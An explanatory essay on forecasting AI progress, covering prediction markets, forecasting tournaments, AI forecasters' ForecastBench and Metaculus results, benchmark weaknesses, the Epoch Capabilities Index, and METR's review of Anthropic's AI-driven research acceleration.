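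Platforms now put more emphasis on enforcing rules against insider trading. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) describes Kalshi's efforts to show that it is policing its markets, and *'Survival is at stake'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that platforms are trying to curb the practice under pressure from Congress. Kalshi's head, Tarek Mansour, says open trading records help expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Strict enforcement would protect ordinary traders, but it would also keep out the people with the best information about AI.

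The law also limits which contracts platforms can offer. American regulators have allowed sports betting but have been wary of contracts on subjects such as war. Polymarket could offer those contracts because it operated offshore. Contracts on employment or benchmark scores are unlikely to cause the same offence, but contracts on deaths caused by AI might. In October 2026, federal regulators and individual states were still fighting over prediction markets.

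## What forecasting tournaments and AI forecasters can add

A forecasting tournament can reward accuracy without requiring anyone to bet, so it avoids many of the legal and financial problems of prediction markets. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much of the research behind modern tournaments. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, he collected roughly 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory.

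### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a contest to see whether better methods could improve forecasts. Five university-based teams answered the same questions about world affairs, such as whether a certain leader would lose power by a certain date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after two years.

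The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6–11% better than untrained ones in each of four years. After the first year, people in teams were about 23% more accurate than people working alone.

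Each year the project also moved the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the next year, whereas nearly all would have dropped out if they had just been lucky.

Finally, an algorithm combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, and then moved the result further from 50%. This last step makes sense if people hold different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, each learns a separate fact, and each ends up at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both facts would be at about 84%, because multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9.

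### What carries over to AI questions

Of the methods used in forecasting tournaments, combining forecasts carries over best to AI questions, and it worked well in the 2022 tournament. Moving the combined forecast further from 50% is riskier for AI questions, because forecasters tend to read the same announcements and benchmark results. If two people both reach 70% from the same fact, their combined forecast should stay at 70%.

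Selecting forecasters for their past accuracy works less well for AI questions. Some of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel were first chosen in the IARPA contest, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. But in 2022 superforecasters predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than AI experts did, despite their skill at geopolitical forecasting. Training people to start from similar past events also helps less when there are few such events, and the arrival of AGI has no past frequency to start from.

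The evidence on longer horizons is mixed. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. But Open Philanthropy found that the accuracy of Metaculus forecasts in its AI tournament did not depend on how long the questions took to resolve after forecasting closed. Only 69 questions had resolved, and none could have run for more than a few years, so this result is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2040.

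### Questions that resolve late or never

Tournament organisers have tried several ways to reward good forecasts on questions that nobody can score soon. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts. If a forecaster reports *f* and the other group's median is *m*, the penalty can be (*f* − *m*)². Forecasters who expect the other group to reason carefully do best to report their honest estimate, because it is also their best guess of that group's median. But someone who thinks the probability is 10% and expects the other group's median to be 2% does best to report 2%.

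In 2021 Ezra Karger, Tetlock and two co-authors tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. People rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes, so the method seems to motivate people to think carefully. But it cannot correct an error that the forecasters share, and forecasters have often shared errors about AI.

Another method replaces one distant question with several that resolve sooner. It works if people with different long-run views expect different short-run results. Suppose an event is 1.5 times as likely on one view as on another. If it happens, the odds in favour of the first view rise by a factor of 1.5. If ten unrelated events of this kind all happen, the odds rise by a factor of about 58.

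Such events are hard to find, as the 2022 tournament showed. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who strongly disagreed about AI risk to look for better indicators. The best ones they found were expected to resolve only a small part of their disagreement.

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Organisers can score the answer only when the condition comes true, so if each condition has a 20% chance, they can score about 20 out of 100 questions. The answers can also mislead people who want to know the effect of a policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes just because a bad economy had helped them win.

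A forecaster can try to remove this problem by holding other causes fixed, for example comparing a Democratic and a Republican win given the same state of the economy. Ten yes-or-no causes produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to consider but not for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no study that measures how well it works.

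### How AI forecasters work

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with software that collects news and combines several forecasts. A system from the company Cassi AI, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out irrelevant or old results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

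Testing AI forecasters on past events is quick but unreliable. Paleka and colleagues found that Google searches restricted to dates before 2020 still returned pages influenced by later events. Searching for "jan 6" brought up articles on US politics, although the date only became politically important in 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. For example, someone in 2025 might test a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the test uses only questions with known answers, the answer has to be no, because a yes could not have been known until 2026.

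*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids these problems by using only questions about future events. Each round has 500 questions, with horizons from a week to ten years. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a forecasting site run by RAND. For these, forecasters normally see the market's probability as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

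Because forecasters answer different questions, the score has to allow for difficulty. On market questions, the Forecasting Research Institute subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own. If *d* is the average difference, the published score is:

100 × [1 − √(*C* + *d*)]

Here *C* is the market's average Brier score across all the resolved questions, about 0.077 in August 2026. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and always saying 50% gives about 50. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what someone would score by submitting the price they had been shown:

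| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| The institute's basic AI models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The institute's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |

### Have AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best of them and the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Comparing its overall accuracy with theirs gave a *p*-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would arise by chance 41% of the time. The *p*-values for systems from xAI and Google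 DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest advantage for either side.

AI reached this level sooner than many people expected. In October 2025, nine months before the institute's announcement, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's post *How well can large language models predict the future?* quoted the forecaster Nate Silver as expecting it to take 10–15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

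Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. According to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, about eight of them answered each question, whereas the company uses at least 16 on even a basic job and lets them work together.

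The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The difference in questions does not seem to have biased the comparison much. When Dominus corrected for how certain the market had been about each question, the superforecasters' result hardly changed. But that result rests on only 57 resolved market questions, and no adjustment can show how well a team of superforecasters would do today.

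Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying can't fully explain Cassi's result, because copying the prices shown would have earned only 70.9 points, and copying up-to-date prices about 72. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

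However, much of the accuracy comes from the market price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had been shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were each significantly more accurate than the price in an uncorrected test, but no entry was after a correction for the number of tests. Without prices, the institute's basic models did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Good scores on market questions are therefore weak evidence that AI forecasts well on subjects without a market, including most long-range questions about AI.

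*AIA Forecaster (2025)* describes another system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but calls the test "a relatively easy forecasting benchmark". Good Judgment has a similar complaint about ForecastBench's questions. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on the same sort of data as the dataset questions. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new situations with little data.

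### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a tournament between bots and professional forecasters that avoids some of these objections. It recruits ten professionals with excellent records and gives them three days for each question. They can see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see those forecasts. According to Metaculus, the bots answered 297 questions in spring 2026, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

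For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the bots' probability and *h* is the professionals'. A negative average means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages:

| Season | Bot team's score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
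| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.0 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did (for example, 41% instead of 50%). At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. The summer result has a *p*-value of 0.935, so it provides almost no evidence that the professionals were better, though it doesn't prove that the teams were equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have had a small real advantage.

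The best individual forecasters were still human in summer 2026. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. In the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete against the site's ordinary users, an AI forecaster from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in August, partway through the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the exact order.

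Selection matters for bots as it did for the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer 2026, far below the best ten. Adding weaker forecasters can make the median worse, particularly if they make similar mistakes. More computation also seems to help. In spring, Metaculus compared eight models with versions that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version did better in all eight cases.

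### Can AI forecast AI progress?

Some questions in these tournaments are about AI, but many of these concern company news, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Nobody seems to have published a large, forward-looking test of how well today's best AI forecasters predict AI capabilities.

The little evidence there is suggests that AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Alexander. OpenAI published a solution to one in September, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.90. A single question is weak evidence, but this forecast was made much closer to the event than the surveys and panels that also missed it.

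AI forecasters may have learned this caution from people. Metaculus tells its bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". About two-thirds of its questions resolve no, so the advice is sensible for most of them. But "no change" has been a poor forecast for AI benchmarks, and a bot that follows the advice on those questions will probably forecast too low.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances, including 1,141 in AI. All six models usually predicted dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. However, the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026, which makes even well-calibrated forecasts look too late.

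Another of their questions avoids this problem because they asked it in advance. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the computer-chores benchmark, was 79.6%, and they asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any model had predicted.

Wu and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4o to predict whether 100 advances in AI would happen, giving both the same background material. People were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. Many of the events had already taken place when people took the test, so some may have remembered results even though the researchers told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and it ran without the software that the best AI forecasters use.

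Newer models can predict the results of small machine-learning experiments fairly well. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. The researchers ran the changed programs and compared the results with predictions from five leading models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted for 82% of the changes whether they would help or hurt, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49).

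All five models that Bansal and colleagues tested predicted changes that were too large on average. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one unit, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (*R*² divided by the published slope of predicted against actual change, or 0.49/0.61). Earlier research that Bansal and colleagues cite found that language models also overestimate effects in social-science experiments. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that the models underestimate large changes. When a result was two units better than before, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. That comparison is less useful because any forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate the most extreme results, even if it is well calibrated.

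Choosing good experiments could help AI companies work faster, but it is not the same as predicting how capable AI will be next year. The experiments started from a working program and took one step at a time, while AI progress also depends on investment, chips and untried methods.

### Conditional and long-run questions

Few real-world conditional or long-run questions have resolved, so Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used computer simulations instead in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran a simulated world partway, gave 24 AI models a written report on it, and asked them what would happen next. They then replayed the world from the same point, typically 1,000 times, with different random events. If something happened in 300 of 1,000 replays, its true probability was about 30%. Replays also show what would have happened under a different policy, which can't be observed in the real world.

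Models handled conditional questions poorly in the strategy game Freeciv. After learning a relevant fact about the future, they moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts became no more accurate. They did better when asked how vaccination would change an epidemic. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine.

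Models also overestimated the probability of rare events. In a simulated city, these events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. If they make similar errors about the real world, their estimates of unlikely catastrophes will be much too high.

The models erred in the other direction on long-run questions about quantities. Lee and colleagues asked them for a value that the result had only a 25% chance of exceeding. In forecasts 150 turns ahead in Freeciv, where most quantities grow strongly, results exceeded that value 56% of the time. The models had the same problem when they forecast historical measles cases in the United States. A forecaster with this weakness would also set its upper estimates too low for a fast-growing quantity such as AI's time horizon.

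These tests probably understate what the best AI forecasters can do, because Lee and colleagues generally used the lowest reasoning setting and gave the models only the report to read. More capable models also made better forecasts in most of the tests. Evidence from real long-run forecasts will take much longer, because ForecastBench began in 2024 and its first ten-year questions will not resolve until 2034.

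## Better measurement of AI capabilities

A forecast is only as useful as the quantity it predicts. For example, the AI Digest volunteers' median forecast for RE-Bench almost exactly matched the reported score. But according to Epoch AI, that score came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven problems. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, so the forecast may have been too low. Even a perfect forecast of the score would have been little help in predicting how soon AI could automate AI research, which is the main reason to follow RE-Bench.

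### How benchmarks go wrong

Benchmarks now become outdated quickly. The best models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the FrontierMath record rose from 2% to 94% in 21 months. Once a record passes 90%, few points remain, and luck and faulty questions can affect them as much as ability does. A forecasting question about a benchmark's top score in 2030 may therefore stop being informative by 2027. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

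Test questions also leak into training data, because models learn from text on the internet. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs in public software, so the correct fixes are public too. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes, or details of the problem text, from memory. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured the effect of leaks on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, by writing about 1,000 new problems in the same style. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did about equally well on both sets. So a leak doesn't always raise scores much, but outsiders can rarely tell how much it has raised a particular score.

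Some benchmarks have wrong answers in their answer keys. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. A model that knows the subject will score lower on such questions than one that has memorised the answer key. People may also disagree about how many questions are faulty, as they have with SWE-bench Verified.

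Results also depend on how much the tester spends. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. Better supporting software can also raise a score a lot, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. A forecast of the "best score" is therefore partly a forecast of how much money and effort people will put into the test. Where the budget is unclear, Cotra assumes in her forecasts for 2026 that the AI can spend about as much as a person would charge for the same task.

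Chatbot Arena avoids leaked questions and wrong answer keys because users write their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer. But companies can tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The public version later ranked 32nd.

Researchers then found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before the launch. Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if the versions are identical. If all 27 are equally good and random variation in the votes gives each rating a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

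Many benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. RE-Bench, for example, rarely requires several tasks at once, while Epoch AI says real AI research involves millions of lines of code. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test closer to real research. They asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique lets an AI system teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. These results are early and cover only one technique, and another might have been easier to match.

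### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to deal with saturation is to combine many benchmarks, so that harder ones can still measure progress when the best models score near the top on easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

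Epoch AI estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. Each benchmark also has a slope *a*, which determines how quickly it saturates as models improve. The expected score is a logistic function of these numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

In log-odds, this is simply *a*(*C* − *D*). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

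In an invented example, an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 120.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 120 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 140 |
| C | Not tested | 27% | 150 |

Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability must be 120. Model B scores 88% on it, a log-odds of about 2, so its ability is 2/0.1 = 20 points higher, at 140. On the hard benchmark, B's log-odds are about −2, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 20 points above B's ability, at 160. Model C scores 27% on the hard benchmark, a log-odds of about −1, so its ability is 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, at 150.

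Models A and C are now on one scale, even though they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that C would score about 95% on the easy benchmark and A about 2% on the hard one. Epoch AI has to estimate the slopes too, so it fits all the numbers at once with a statistical method that also estimates their uncertainty.

The comparison depends on models like B that have scores on both benchmarks, and it works best when those scores are not near 0% or 100%. If B's score on the easy benchmark rose from 50% to 51%, its estimated ability would rise by 0.4 points, but a rise from 98% to 99% would add 7 points. The index therefore still needs new, hard benchmarks as models improve.

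The size of a point is arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings.

In January 2026 the highest score was 154, held by Gemini 3 Pro, and the record had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. At that rate, the 7 points in the example equal more than five months of progress, and the 0.4 points about nine days. Cotra forecast a record of 169 at the end of 2026, in line with the trend, and estimated that this would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath record had already reached 94% by September, so either AI in general was ahead of Cotra's forecast or mathematics had advanced faster than other skills.

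### Evidence that progress sped up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind the index and proposed using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, such as one caused by AI automating its own development. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this because scores rise fastest in the middle of the range even when progress is steady.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It fitted several curves to past data, some steady and some accelerating, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Reasoning models seem to have been the main cause of the acceleration. On the ECI, growth in the top score roughly doubled during 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

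These three results are less independent than they look, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. The finding also depends on an ECI point representing the same amount of progress at 120 as at 150. If the formula places the hard benchmarks too far above the easy ones, recent progress will look faster than it was.

The most common criticism of the index is that a single number hides uneven abilities. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is excellent in its field. The single factor that Ruan and colleagues found also left about a fifth of the variation in models' scores unexplained. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI are a particular problem if analysts want to put people on the same scale, because one difficulty rating can't be right for both.

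How much this matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. The ECI is a reasonable summary for someone asking whether overall AI progress is speeding up. A government worried about hacking would learn more from a forecast of hacking ability, since a model with an ECI score of 170 could be strong or weak at hacking.

### Measuring AI's effects directly

Benchmark scores and practical usefulness can grow at different rates. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become more impressive as fast as people who think AGI is close expect, but more useful at the pace that people who think it is far away expect.

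Revenue is a possible exception. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers evidently found the products worth paying for. Todd thinks revenue is more likely to understate AI's value than overstate it, because competition from free models keeps prices low.

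But the growth rate of total revenue can rise even if no company's does. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $2 billion and grows tenfold. Their total revenue grows 4.6-fold in the first year and 5.9-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of it. Forecasters should therefore extrapolate each company's revenue separately.

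Randomised trials measure usefulness more directly, but METR (2026) considers its own trial method unreliable now that so many developers avoid working without AI. Surveys are easier to run but harder to interpret. METR distinguishes between AI's effect on how fast people work and its effect on the value of their work. For example, a researcher who used to complete one important analysis a day might use AI to complete it along with five minor ones that would each have taken another day. The researcher is now working six times as fast, but the value of their work has barely changed if the extra analyses are hardly worth having.

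A company's surveys of its own staff have further problems. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing weakened it, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Companies also record how much of their code AI writes. This is more objective, but a large rise in code can produce a much smaller rise in research. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. In a discussion of Anthropic's code output on a post by METR researcher Kwa, one commenter gave an example from product development, where their team could test more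 ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

### What METR found at Anthropic

AI companies have better data than outsiders, including results from models they have not released. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside review of such data so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

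The central published measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

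*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise progressed at the old rate, but that argument doesn't fit the internal models.

METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026)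 reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed evidence from the published report, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. METR said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe.

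METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose that access if it criticises their redactions.

An earlier episode shows how outside access can correct a company's public account. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

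METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Forecasters who had only the public report could not tell how close the estimated speed-up was to 2. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

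### Google's steady index

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

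The disagreement is partly about causes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Both explanations could be right, because the companies may have spent their money or used AI differently. METR's figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included all developers' models, which is also consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than its rivals.

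The two reports don't measure quite the same thing either. Google's finding is about the whole research process, while METR's is about progress on well-specified tasks, which AI can practise most easily. Google also assessed itself, while METR is an outside group. Without the data behind both indices, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is real.

Google's position became less clear a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities. This may be consistent with the October report, because if each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress steady. The pace may also have changed, since Google released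 more Gemini 4 models between the two reports.

### What makes a measure easy to forecast

A measure that people can forecast years ahead needs room for scores to rise, rules that stay the same, someone independent to run it, and a published history long enough to show a trend. The first two requirements conflict, because a fixed set of tasks soon saturates and adding harder ones changes what the score means. METR faced this choice with its time horizon in 2026 and added longer tasks. The ECI handles the conflict better than most measures because it estimates how much harder each new benchmark is than the old ones. But its past scores can change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks, and the number has grown from 37 in January 2026 to 41.

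Independent testing matters because companies choose favourable conditions. Epoch AI, for example, measured a lower FrontierMath score for o3 than OpenAI had reported. Independent testers also need to publish their rules. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, lists in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* how many questions each test has, how often the firm repeats them and how it grades the answers. In one test, IFBench, models answer each of the 294 questions five times. Some of the graders are AI models themselves. Google's Gemini 4 Argon judges a test of video-making, so replacing it with another model could change the scores even if the videos stayed the same.

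| Measure | Room to grow | Stable rules | Independent | Published history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Little left | Mostly | Partly, as companies also report their own scores | Since late 2024 |
| ECI | Yes | Partly, as benchmarks change | Mostly | Several years |
| METR's time horizon | Only with longer tasks | Partly, as tasks change | Yes | Models since 2019 |
| Chatbot Arena | Yes | Partly, as settings change | Yes, but companies can tune models to it | Several years |
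| AI companies' revenue | Yes | Yes, if the question defines revenue | No | Several years |
| Anthropic's internal index | Less and less, as its benchmarks saturate | Hard for outsiders to check | METR examined it once | Partly |

None of these measures meets all four requirements. For forecasts of general ability over several years, the ECI comes closest. Question writers should specify whether later corrections to the index count, so that forecasters can include possible changes in their uncertainty. Revenue is a good measure to use alongside the ECI because it has no ceiling and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions.

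The public index can also be used as a rough check on claims about acceleration. The top score was 154 in January 2026, and at 15.5 points a year it would reach about 169 by the end of the year. If the whole field had sped up by METR's factor of 1.4, it would reach about 176, and at 1.9 about 183. These differences are large enough to detect without access to a company's files, although the index misses models that companies haven't released.

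For those models, outsiders could ask for less information, but more often. Anthropic let METR publish the figure of 1.9 and its confidence interval while withholding most of the evidence behind its conclusions. If METR or a similar group repeated the calculation every six months at each leading company, forecasters would have a series to extrapolate, and the companies would not have to reveal how they train their models.
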